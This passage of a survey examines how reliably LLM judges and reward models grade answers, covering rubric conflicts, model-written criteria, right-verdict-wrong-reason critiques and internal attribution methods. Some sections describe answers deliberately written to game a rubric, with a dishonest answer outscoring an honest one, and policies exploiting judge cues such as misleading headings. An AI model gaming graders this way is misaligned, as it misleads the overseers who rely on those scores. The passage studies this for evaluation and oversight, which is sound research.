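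Many rubrics don't specify how the judge should settle a conflict between criteria. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks how to get to campus. Answer A offers two options, walking and the bus, and mentions cost, while Answer B briefly recommends one.

| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
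| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| A's score | | | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| B's score | | | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting, and B wins by the same margin under the second. The rubric allows both weightings, so the winner depends on an unwritten choice between them even if every grade is correct.

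Pan and colleagues turn this into a test by calculating A's score minus B's under every weighting the rubric allows. The rubric supports A only if the smallest difference is above zero, and B only if the largest is below zero. In the travel example, the differences run from −0.40 to +0.40, so the rubric supports neither. If the developer also required the first two criteria to carry at least 60% of the weight, the difference would be at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and A would win under every remaining weighting.

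If a rubric specifies only that each criterion has some positive weight, it supports one answer over another when that answer is better on at least one criterion and worse on none (the Pareto rule). This rule favours neither of the two answers about sodium bicarbonate in the earlier example, even with correct grades, because only P shows the arithmetic and only Q recommends the right dose. The printed weights, 3 for the arithmetic and 5 for the dose, favour Q.

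Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether judges respect this limit. It uses simple tasks, such as comparing two numbers, in which a program can verify five yes-or-no criteria. In the most controlled test, the judges received a list of which answer won each criterion instead of the answers themselves. The prompt also contained the Pareto rule, an instruction to report conflicts as undetermined, and an explicit ban on weights, priorities and majority votes.

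Six open-weight judges without reasoning enabled correctly judged all 2,855 pairs without a conflict. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they named an unsupported winner from 9% (Mistral Small) to 81% (GLM-4-9B) of the time. The researchers then swapped the labels A and B. In all 577 cases where a judge chose the same answer after the swap, that answer had won more criteria, so the judges' stable choices matched the majority vote that the prompt had banned. Many other choices depended on position. GLM-4-9B chose whichever answer came first on 766 of the conflicts.

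Reasoning almost removed the error. Three judges with reasoning enabled broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments on exact grades. They also passed every control, so they were not calling everything undetermined.

That test supplied both the grades and the rule. In ordinary use, the judge has to read the answers, and the rubric often has no rule. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger judge, the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. It never picked a winner when the prompt included the Pareto rule. When the prompt left the trade-offs open, it picked one in 176 of 400 judgments, even though its own grades showed the conflict each time. In 119 of those judgments (29.8% of all 400), it didn't state what decided the verdict. The output format also differed between the two prompts, so the missing rule may not be the only reason for the difference.

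Picking a winner when criteria conflict isn't necessarily a mistake. A person asked which answer is better would probably put a correct answer ahead of a concise one without being told to, and a reward model that leaves every conflict undecided gives the policy nothing to learn from. But the preference that decided the verdict appears in neither the rubric nor the critique. If the judge had stated it, the overseer could at least have disagreed with it.

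A declared trade-off can use ranges of weights instead of exact ones. In one of the paper's tests, on human comparisons of AI models under four criteria, each weight could range from 0.20 to 0.40. An answer that wins on three criteria and loses on one leads by at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so the rule decides in its favour. Using these ranges raised the share of comparisons with a supported winner from 78.0% to 80.5%. The winner differed from the person's overall preference in 3.9% of the newly decided cases, compared with 0.9% under the Pareto rule alone.

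A more cautious version of the rule let the safety criterion have a weight of up to 0.55. If safety is the only criterion against an answer, that answer's margin can then be as low as 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, and the rule gives no verdict. An overseer can read both rules, compare what they permit, and send the undecided cases to a person.

### Criteria written by models and by people

All these tests take the criteria as given. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models write good criteria. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. Many pairs were chosen because the worse answer looks better, for example because it is at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident. Annotators who had not seen the answers wrote yes-or-no criteria from the prompt alone, and a senior reviewer merged the two drafts for each prompt.

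The researchers then had each judge choose between the answers without criteria, with criteria it wrote itself, and with the human criteria. The table gives the accuracy of five of the seven judges.

| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
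| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and some judges score lower because doing well on these pairs requires ignoring appearances. All seven judges were more accurate with human criteria than with their own, by 22 to 28 points. The stronger judges gained about as much as the weaker ones, so the judges' errors seem to come more from choosing criteria than from applying them.

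In *RubricBench*, five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they produced matched nothing on the human list. The paper calls these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh, since a criterion can be sensible even if the annotators didn't think of it. More computation didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with 4 generated rubrics to 46.8% with 32, while Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 75.4% with 2 human criteria to 85.3% with 8.

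In one case that shows what the models tend to miss, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human criteria require the answer to point out that the rate is missing and ask for it. The model's rubric checks the calculation, so it rewards an answer that assumes 3% and penalizes one that asks for the rate. An overseer could find this fault just by reading the rubric next to the prompt.

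These results may not carry over to training models on medical tasks, as Gunjal and colleagues describe. In their work, criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer did about as well as physicians' criteria. The models in *RubricBench* had no reference answer, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult pairs.

### Rubrics that reward unfounded answers

The missing interest rate is an example of a wider class of tasks where the honest answer is that the question can't be answered. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 of these tasks. Each has a small packet of documents and a question that calls for a firm conclusion the documents don't support. A certificate, hidden from the rubric writer, lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and what it may not claim.

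The test has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents.
2. A second model, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score highly.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores this answer and an honest reference answer under the rubric.
4. A checker, again Claude Opus 5, decides whether the high-scoring answer violates the certificate.

The rubric fails if the dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one. In one example, the question required a precise probability that a drug prevents an illness, but the documents reported no prevention trials. One criterion gave full credit for a probability of zero, as if missing evidence were evidence of no effect. An answer that followed the rubric scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

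Rubrics from eleven models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, with the newest large models at the lower end. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics that followed the certificates never failed on those 45. The checker used the same certificates, which makes this result less impressive, but it does show that a rubric can withstand this kind of attack if its writer knows the limits of the evidence. With only a general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence, rubrics from three of the better models still failed on 22%, 36% and 49% of the difficult tasks.

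The measured failure rate depends heavily on the checker. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics and their answers and scores fixed and changed only the checker. The failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. The other two checkers flagged everything that Claude Opus 5 flagged and more. Claude Opus 5 was also the checker behind the 8% to 26% rates, so those may be too low, unless the other checkers were too strict. Results also vary between drafts of a rubric. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 tasks, 27 tasks had some drafts that failed and some that didn't, so approving one rubric gives little assurance about the next one from the same model.

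### How accurate the grades are

A grade can be wrong even when the criterion is good. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) first tested whether the wording of a criterion is enough to predict its grade. They had Qwen2.5-7B grade answers from four models against the physicians' criteria in HealthBench, then trained a classifier to predict each grade from the criterion alone, without access to the conversation or the answer. The classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on passes and on fails) was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

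A judge that reads every answer carefully would produce the same pattern, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, answers from small models will usually fail a criterion that asks for an exact starting dose. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this, and ran two further experiments that address it.

In the first test, another model wrote one answer to meet a criterion and one to violate it, and the judge graded both. In 37.7% of 493 pairs, the judge passed the answer written to meet the criterion and failed the other. It did the reverse in 17.8% and gave both answers the same grade in the remaining 44.5%. Passing or failing each answer at random with equal probability would give 25%, 25% and 50%, so the judge did only a little better than chance.

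In the second experiment, the researchers kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The grade changed as expected for 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. In most other cases, the judge failed the answer under both versions of the criterion. Some of those grades may be right. For example, an answer that mentions no dose fails both a criterion asking for a low dose and one asking for a high dose. The first experiment is therefore stronger evidence. However, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote its test answers, and although the researchers checked them by hand, some may not have met or violated the criterion as intended.

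The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is also small and dates from 2024. On TradeoffBench's simple, checkable criteria, GPT-6.1-sol made no errors on the 400 control judgments under an explicit rule, so the Qwen2.5-7B results don't show what the best judges can do. They matter because developers often use small, cheap judges to grade responses against rubrics during training.

### What changes when code combines the grades

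If a program combines the judge's grades into a verdict, several of the faults above become impossible. In one *RubricBench* case, a judge given human criteria noted that answer B lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose B anyway for its better explanation. A program can't override a grade in that way, apply a majority vote that the rules forbid, or reach a different verdict from the same grades when the answers swap places.

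The program also forces someone to write down the trade-off, which may still be a bad one. In another *RubricBench* case, a judge chose an answer because it met four of the five criteria, although the one it missed was essential. A program with equal weights would make the same choice, which is the compensation problem described earlier, but an overseer could at least see the weights.

When the verdict is a weighted sum of the grades, R² is 1 by construction, so the overseer also loses schematic adherence as a warning sign. A judge's preference for long answers, which might otherwise show up as a gap between its grades and its verdicts, would then be hidden in the grades.

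Pan and colleagues observed errors of this kind in MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. On 23 pairs, all four people agreed on the grades, and those grades favored different answers on different criteria, so the Pareto rule allows no winner. Four judge models with reasoning enabled received the rule but still named winners, in 36% of GPT-6.1-sol's valid judgments and 86% of Qwen3.5-9B's. Each of those verdicts followed from the judge's own grades, which lacked the conflict found in the people's grades. A program applying the rule to the judges' grades would have named the same winners.

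The researchers also applied the Pareto rule by program, without a judge, to the human grades in MultiPref. The result contradicted a person's overall preference in 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%) when the program used that person's own grades, and in 780 (28.8%) when it used the average of the other three people's grades. The gap was about the same size when the program used one other person's grades instead of the average. Some of the agreement with a person's own grades may come from people adjusting their grades to fit a preference they already had. Even so, a program can apply a rule perfectly and still reward answers that the people it is meant to represent don't prefer, because they would have graded the criteria differently.

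## Comparisons of stated reasons with reference reasons

A judge can choose the answer people prefer but give a reason that none of them would accept. Random guessing between two answers is right half the time, and a judge that ignores what the answers say and always picks the longer one is right whenever the better answer is longer. If the better answer is longer in 70% of a benchmark's pairs, this judge has the same accuracy as one that checks the facts and scores 70%. Their critiques might distinguish them, so researchers test whether a judge's reasons are sound by comparing its critiques with the reasons that people or stronger models gave for the same preference.

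A bad reason does the most direct harm when another model acts on it. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which a judge reviews machine-written explanations of recommendations, and its reason for rejecting one becomes the instruction for rewriting it. If the judge correctly rejects an explanation but names the wrong fault, the rewrite will fix the wrong thing. When the policy receives only the verdict, a bad reason matters because it may show what the judge rewards.

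### Counting the points a judge recovers

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced a measure called *rationale consistency*. They sampled 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compare two answers and explain their preferences. The sample covers general conversation, code, science and several languages. They used GPT-5 to split the experts' comments into single, specific points and to remove duplicates and vague remarks such as "better overall". This left three to seven points per comparison, with an average of 4.4.

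The judge under test lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Another language model scores how fully each human point appears in the judge's list, from 0 (absent, contradicted or too vague) to 1 (the same problem with the same evidence). Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point, so "B follows the instructions better" can't earn credit for several. For one comparison,

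recovered share = total matching score / number of human points

and rationale consistency is the average of these shares. In one creative-writing case, the experts made three points, including that a story confusingly gave a dragon the name of an existing character. Gemini 2.0 Flash mentioned the dragon but not the confusion. It earned 0.25 for that and nothing for the other two points, so its share was 0.25/3, or 8.3%.

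The paper's main example is a request for "powerful ads" for a product called Tips. The ads should tell people to play their game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. The experts and two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, preferred answer B.

| Experts' point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the product name | missed | found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | missed | missed |
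| A's ads are longer than 100 characters | missed | found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | missed | found |

o3-mini and o3 reached the same verdict, but Wang and colleagues credit o3-mini with 0 of 4 points and o3 with 3. o3-mini's stated reasons were that B has a heading describing its ads as under 100 characters, uses emoji and labels each option clearly. The heading should worry an overseer most, because if o3-mini relied on it, a policy could earn a higher score by adding such a heading to ads of any length.

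The example also shows that a reference can be debatable. The user didn't say whether the limit was in characters or words. Answer A's four ads contain about 65 words in total, so if the user meant words, A kept to the limit and o3's matching reason is wrong. Whether hashtags suit an ad is largely a matter of taste.

Across 19 models, the best rationale consistency scores were only about 0.4. The measure also showed differences between models with similar accuracy. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower, and Gemini 3 Flash trailed Gemini 3 Pro in a similar way.

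Wang and colleagues call this fault "deceptive alignment", by which they mean that a judge gives right answers for wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training to conceal different goals. The measure doesn't test for intent to deceive, and o3-mini's remarks about emoji suggest that it read the ads shallowly, not that it tried to hide something.

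Several checks suggest that the measure is repeatable. When the researchers replaced the matching model, Qwen3 Plus, with DeepSeek-R1, the two sets of scores agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.983). The judges also ranked in a similar order on 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85). The researchers inspected 93 of GPT-5's lists and found them faithful to the experts' comments.

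Repeatable scores can still be wrong, because both matching models could make the same mistakes. In one printed case, about a tool for updating old Python code, the experts objected that an answer's command did not target the imports the user had asked about. The matching model credited a judge with making this point, although the judge had written that the answer failed to mention adjusting imports by hand.

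A best score near 0.4 may also make judges look worse than they are. Each list pools the comments of three experts and keeps only faults, so a judge that uses one of its five reasons to praise an answer may get no credit for it. If the list has seven points, five reasons can earn at most 5/7. Wang and colleagues don't report what share of the points another expert would recover. If it were 0.5, the best judges would be close to human performance. The measure is also too lenient in one way, because it doesn't penalize false reasons. A judge that finds two of the experts' points and invents three faults gets the same score as one that finds the same two and adds three true remarks.

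### Counting correct verdicts that miss the main reason

Lai and colleagues, whose *R-Align* supplied the earlier example about the presentation, use a pass-or-fail test instead. A grading model reads a reference explanation, picks out the factors that decided the preference, and checks whether the judge's critique identifies them. Their measure is

spurious correctness = correct verdicts whose critique fails / all correct verdicts

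The table gives results on HelpSteer3. RRM-32B is a specialized judge that reasons before its verdict.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Spurious correctness | Verdict and critique both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |

In 1,000 comparisons, RRM-32B would pick the preferred answer about 747 times but miss the reference reason in about 441 of them. An overseer who looked only at accuracy would find the four judges similar.

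Strong judges look much better on this measure than on rationale consistency, although both draw on the same experts' comments. This is probably because rationale consistency requires every point on the list, while a critique can pass Lai and colleagues' test by naming the decisive one. Strong judges seem to find the main reason in most of their correct verdicts but miss many lesser points.

Gemini 3 Pro's 5.6% needs particular caution, because Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations and did the grading. On HelpSteer3, it based the explanations on experts' comments, whose findings it had to treat as fact. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference have no such comments, so Gemini 3 Pro was told which answer was preferred and had to explain why it was better. If it found no important difference, it had to justify the label by tone, brevity or formatting. These references therefore have the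 weaknesses described earlier for explanations written after the verdict. On PPE-Preference, Gemini 3 Pro chose the preferred answer only 62.7% of the time, less often than most of the judges, but just 1.6% of its correct verdicts counted as spurious. That low rate must partly reflect Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with itself.

Lai and colleagues checked the grading against human judgment on 53 HelpSteer3 cases in which Qwen3-14B had given the right verdict. People decided whether each critique was consistent with the reference, and Gemini 3 Pro's decisions had an F1 score of 0.90 against theirs. F1 combines the share of real matches that a grader finds with the share of its claimed matches that are real, and a perfect score is 1. If about 60% of the critiques really matched, as Qwen3-14B's overall rate suggests, a grader that passed every critique would score 0.75, so 0.90 is good but far from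 perfect. The people checking also saw only one judge's critiques and took the references as given, so their decisions can't show whether Gemini 3 Pro favours critiques like its own.

### Other sources of reference reasons

Human-written reasons avoid some of this circularity. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and write a reason for each judgment on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They then used a language-inference model to estimate how much of each person's reasoning followed from a judge's critique. The average score across twelve judges was 36 to 39 out of 100 when the judge's verdict matched the person's, and 21 to 23 when it did not.

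Critiques for wrong verdicts resemble human reasoning less, but they are no less coherent to a reader. People who read these critiques without seeing the answers inferred the judge's wrong verdict from 87% of them and the correct verdict from 2%. An overseer who checks only whether the critique supports the verdict would miss most of these errors.

The coverage scores are rough. Mikhailov and colleagues did not check them against human judgments, and only one annotator labelled each pair, with a review afterwards. They acknowledge that the human reasons may leave out valid ones.

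Researchers can largely avoid that last problem by planting the difference between the answers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, had GPT-4o write a correct answer and a flawed copy containing an invented fact, a reversed inference, an overclaim or an omitted qualification. If the planted flaw is the only important difference, a judge that prefers the correct answer for some other reason has chosen correctly for the wrong reason.

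Claude Sonnet 4.6, a separate model, judged whether the critiques behind correct verdicts identified the flaw. It agreed with a human annotator on 91.7% of 120 critiques and never accepted one that the annotator rejected. The annotator could see the model's labels, which may have raised the agreement. On a set of hard items, the share of supported verdicts ranged from 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Even these two models' 95% intervals overlap (11% to 78% and 75% to 100%), and Li and colleagues call the measure exploratory.

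Their results also show a problem with measuring reasons only on correct verdicts, as spurious correctness does. GPT-4o-mini's critiques identified the flaw for 75.0% of the correct verdicts checked. But it gave so few correct verdicts on the hard items that it got both the verdict and the flaw right only 20.3% of the time, compared with 76.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An overseer should therefore ask for both figures.

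### Checking a critique without a reference explanation

*Judging the Justification* introduces DeCert, a system that scores a critique without a reference explanation. Its developers first set criteria and weights. For code and science questions, for example, correctness has a weight of 0.40 and clarity 0.15. DeCert then breaks the critique into separate claims and computes three scores.

*Soundness* measures whether the claims are true and follow from one another. Suppose a critique concludes that B is more accurate because B gives the right date. If the claim about the date scores 0.2, the conclusion can't score above 0.2, however well it follows. Each criterion takes the score of its weakest claim. A criterion with no claims scores 1, so a judge could get a high soundness score by writing very little.

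*Coverage* guards against that. GPT-4o-mini reads the question and the answers, but not the critique or verdict, and lists up to six issues that should matter to the comparison. Coverage is the share of those issues that the critique addresses, weighted by importance and reduced when the matching claims are doubtful. So DeCert does use a kind of reference, but a poor one. On 500 comparisons that people had annotated, GPT-4o-mini found only 29% of the issues they had listed, and the larger GPT-4o found 30%. A critique can therefore lose coverage for omitting something trivial, or get full coverage while missing the fault a person would care about most.

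*Decision support* measures whether the conclusions that pass DeCert's checks are enough to secure the verdict. Each criterion has a comparison value from −1 (strongest preference for B) to +1 (strongest preference for A). A critique may establish only a range for this value, and a criterion it leaves open keeps the full range. DeCert computes the minimum support for A by multiplying the lowest value in each criterion's range by that criterion's weight and adding the results.

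Suppose a judge prefers A, and the three criteria have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The critique establishes a value of at least 0.4 for A on the first criterion and leaves the other two open. Then

minimum support for A = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.3

This minimum is below zero, so the critique does not guarantee the verdict. A may well be better, but B would win if it were far ahead on the two criteria the critique leaves open. If the critique also established that the answers tie on both, the minimum would rise to 0.2, and A would win in every remaining case. DeCert adds 1 to the minimum and halves the result to get a score between 0 and 1, which gives 0.35 in the original case and 0.60 with the ties. Pan and colleagues' test for rubrics uses similar arithmetic, but it fixes the grades and varies the weights.

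The standard is strict. Even the highest possible value on the first criterion would give a minimum of 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0, which is not above zero. A judge that wrote only "B recommends a dangerous dose" would fail for not discussing clarity, although most people would accept that reason as sufficient. Decision support also measures consistency rather than soundness.

An example in the paper shows how the scores differ. The question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly gives about 6.62 hours, while B gives about five minutes because of a unit conversion error. Two critiques prefer A. One identifies the conversion error, but the other calls "about 5 minutes" factually correct and prefers A partly because it uses the usual rounded speed of light.

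| Critique | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the error | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Accepts the wrong answer as correct | 0.232 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.488 |

The combined score is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so a zero on any one makes it zero. The false critique's perfect decision-support score is odd, because only conclusions that pass the checks should count towards it. Perhaps the threshold for passing was low. In any case, an overseer shouldn't read a high decision-support score as evidence that the reasons are true.

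The developers tested the measures by damaging critiques in known ways. The soundness score detected most invented evidence but missed most of the other damage. The table shows how often the other scores fell noticeably.

| Damage to the critique | Coverage | Decision support | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Supporting reasons removed | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
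| Verdict reversed | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

The combined score still misses about a third of the critiques with supporting reasons removed, unsurprisingly, given how incomplete the lists of issues are. It also raises false alarms, falling noticeably in 16.5% of cases when the developers added a true statement about a strength of the losing answer. Training a judge on this score, as the developers do, could discourage it from mentioning such strengths.

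### Why a matching reason may not be the cause

In the flour example, length alone decided the verdicts. The critique that credited A with the right amount would pass Lai and colleagues' test because it includes the reference point, while the critique that correctly gave length as the reason would fail. Measures based on reference reasons can therefore score a rationalization above an accurate report of a bad preference.

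Language models have been trained on plenty of the kind of text these measures reward. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* points out that training a system on human explanations mainly makes its explanations plausible and does not guarantee that they are faithful. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a model that gives a coherent psychological account of a choice may have produced a rationale without identifying the source of the decision, and that it should be credited only with the rationale.

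A match between stated and reference reasons is still some evidence when the judge wrote its reasons before its verdict, as o3 did, because the verdict could then draw on them. A mismatch is weak evidence of a bad preference, as the presentation example showed.

DeCert came closer to a causal test by editing one answer so that an important issue changed, then checking whether the critique changed too. On about 1,000 edited pairs, Llama 3.1 8B without DeCert training updated its assessment 64.5% of the time, and 34.0% of the time it repeated a claim that was no longer true. The figures for Qwen3-8B, also without DeCert training, were 87.2% and 30.5%. The test shows whether critiques respond to the answers, but a judge could pass it even if its verdicts depended on length. The paper acknowledges that its analyses don't establish faithfulness. An overseer could extend the test by also recording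 whether the verdict changes, and by comparing the result with edits that change only the length.

The reference may also omit valid reasons. Lai and colleagues concede that several lines of reasoning may support the same preference, but reply that the strongest judges have very low rates of spurious correctness, which suggests that good judges converge on the same reasons. That inference is reasonable for a wrong calculation, which has one obvious fault, but less convincing for a poem or a letter of apology. Models trained on similar text may converge because they have similar tendencies, and a person with a different but reasonable objection would be marked wrong.

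### Why stronger judges usually do better

The most obvious explanation for the strong models' scores is that they can check more. A judge has to count characters to notice that an ad is too long, and redo a calculation to find an error. Reasoning before the verdict gives the judge room to do this. Lai and colleagues tested several models with and without extended reasoning, and on HelpSteer3 most had less spurious correctness with it.

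| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | 20.5% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 29.5% |

But a strong reasoning model wrote the references, so similar models may agree with them partly because they notice and emphasize the same things. A more capable model may also be better at predicting what an expert would write, regardless of what decided its own verdict. We can't tell from the scores alone whether higher agreement comes from these effects or from better checking. Writing more doesn't seem to explain much of it. In Mikhailov and colleagues' study, critiques were about twice as long when judges assessed one criterion at a time, but they covered only slightly more of the human reasoning (31.1 compared with 29.4).

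Reasoning at length doesn't always help. RRM-32B and RM-R1 both do so, but RRM-32B had the highest rate of all the judges in *R-Align*, and one version of RM-R1 had a rate of 50.7%. Their developers trained both models mainly to get the verdict right.

DeepSeek-V3.2 is a clearer exception, because the comparison is between two modes of the same model. On all three benchmarks, its verdicts were more accurate with reasoning, but its critiques missed the reference reason more often. Lai and colleagues don't explain why. While reasoning, the model may have found the decisive fault but left it out of a shorter final critique. If the grader was given only that critique, it would count the verdict as spurious. Grading the full reasoning against the same references would test this explanation.

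## Evidence from inside the network

In the experiments on cues and critiques, researchers change a judge's input and record its output. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so researchers can also record its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes to produce a score) and change them during a run. This can reveal influences that no critique mentions. It can also mislead, because finding information in a network is much easier than showing that the network relied on it.

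### Readable, influential and used

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, distinguish three claims that call for different evidence. Length is a convenient example.

A probe is enough to show that the activations contain an answer's length. This finding is of little use in an audit, because a network that has just processed 300 tokens would almost certainly carry some trace of how many there were.

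Researchers have to intervene on the activations to show that changing them changes the verdict. They can *steer* the network by adding a direction to its internal state, *ablate* a component by removing its output, or *patch* it by copying in activations from a run on a different input. If the intervention changes the verdict more than an equally large random change does, the altered activations can affect the verdict. But steering may push the network into a state that no real answer would produce.

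To show that the judge used length, researchers would have to show that ordinary differences in length affected its verdicts through those activations. They might remove only the length information from them and check that verdicts stop depending on length but otherwise stay the same. An overseer needs this kind of evidence to know whether a critique is faithful, because a critique that doesn't mention length is incomplete only if length affected the verdict. A probe can't establish whether it did.

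### Splitting a scalar score by layer

A scalar head computes its score as r = w · h + b, where h is the network's internal state at the last token. Each layer adds its output to h, so an overseer can split the score exactly among the layers.

The list of numbers that the network keeps for each token is called the *residual stream*. It starts as the token's embedding, its entry in a learned table. Each layer then adds to the list twice. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's list separately. No part overwrites the list, so for a network with L layers, the state at the last token is

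h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

where e is the embedding, a is what an attention part added and m is what an MLP added. Multiplying a sum by w gives the same result as multiplying each term by w and then adding, so

r = w·e + (w·a₁ + w·m₁) + … + (w·a_L + w·m_L) + b

Each product is one component's contribution to the score. With 32 layers, Skywork's reward model has 64 components besides the embedding and the constant.

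Llama-based models such as Skywork's divide h by a measure of its overall size before passing it to the head. The split is still exact if the overseer divides every term by that measure, but the measure depends on all the terms together. Nadaf simplifies the formula by treating the division as part of w.

In the three-entry example used earlier, h was (2, −1, 0.5), the weights were (0.4, 0.3, −0.2), and the score was 0.4 plus the constant. Suppose two layers built that state:

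| Source | What it adds to the state | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.2 |
| Layer 1 | (1, −1, 0.5) | 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0 |
| Layer 2 | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.2 |
| Total | (2, −1, 0.5) | 0.4 |

Layer 1 contributes nothing. But suppose layer 2 adds its 0.5 only when the second entry is negative, and layer 1 makes it negative. Without layer 1, layer 2 would add nothing and the score would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, so half the score depends on layer 1. The sum shows which layer added each part of the score to the state, but not what caused the layer to add it.

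The opposite mistake is also possible, because removing a layer that makes a large contribution may barely change the score if a later layer compensates.

### Comparing contributions with swaps

Nadaf's *reward-lens* library computes this split. Nadaf ran it on Skywork's model and ArmoRM, using about 695 preference pairs for each. For each of helpfulness, safety and correctness, the last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs. In Skywork's model, the gap between the two answers' scores typically reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. An overseer might conclude that the late layers determine which answer scores higher.

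Nadaf then tested the components by patching. The model runs on the preferred answer, but one component's output is replaced with its output from the run on the rejected answer, and the library records how much the score changes. The table shows the rank correlation between the size of each component's contribution and the size of its effect. This correlation is 1 when the two orders agree, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

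| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

These correlations come from only three pairs of answers per model, one for each quality, rather than from all 695 pairs. Patching all 64 components takes about half an hour per pair on one processor, compared with ten seconds for the split, so patching every pair for one model would take about two weeks.

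There is also reason to doubt these results, because swapping the first layer's MLP output on Skywork's helpfulness pair changed the score by 30.31, while the average helpfulness gap between two answers was only 6.4. The swap combines the first-layer output for one text with the rest of the computation for another, and the two texts' words don't line up, so it probably scrambled the input instead of removing one reason for the score.

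The last three MLPs had the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but swapping them had almost no effect. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, with parallel paths making up for the missing component. That can't be right for the last MLP, because only the rescaling and the head come after it. Swapping its output at the last token should change the score by roughly the difference between its two contributions. The swapping procedure may explain the result instead. The library copies activations position by position and stops where the shorter text ends. If the preferred answer is longer, the copying stops before its last token, which is the only one the head reads.

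ArmoRM has no single w because its gate changes the weights from prompt to prompt. Nadaf instead uses the plain average of the model's 19 heads, so the split only approximates ArmoRM's real score.

Mukherjee and Sitaram provide stronger evidence by comparing components' direct contributions to the verdict with the effect of knocking the components out. The rank correlation was 0.31 across 41 generative judges and 0.32 for scalar reward models. They estimate that 82% of the effect behind biased verdicts was indirect, passing through other components as layer 1's effect does in the example. Direct contributions therefore seem to predict causal effects only weakly, whereas Nadaf's negative averages might suggest that the two are inversely related. An overseer can use the split between direct and indirect effects to decide where to intervene first.

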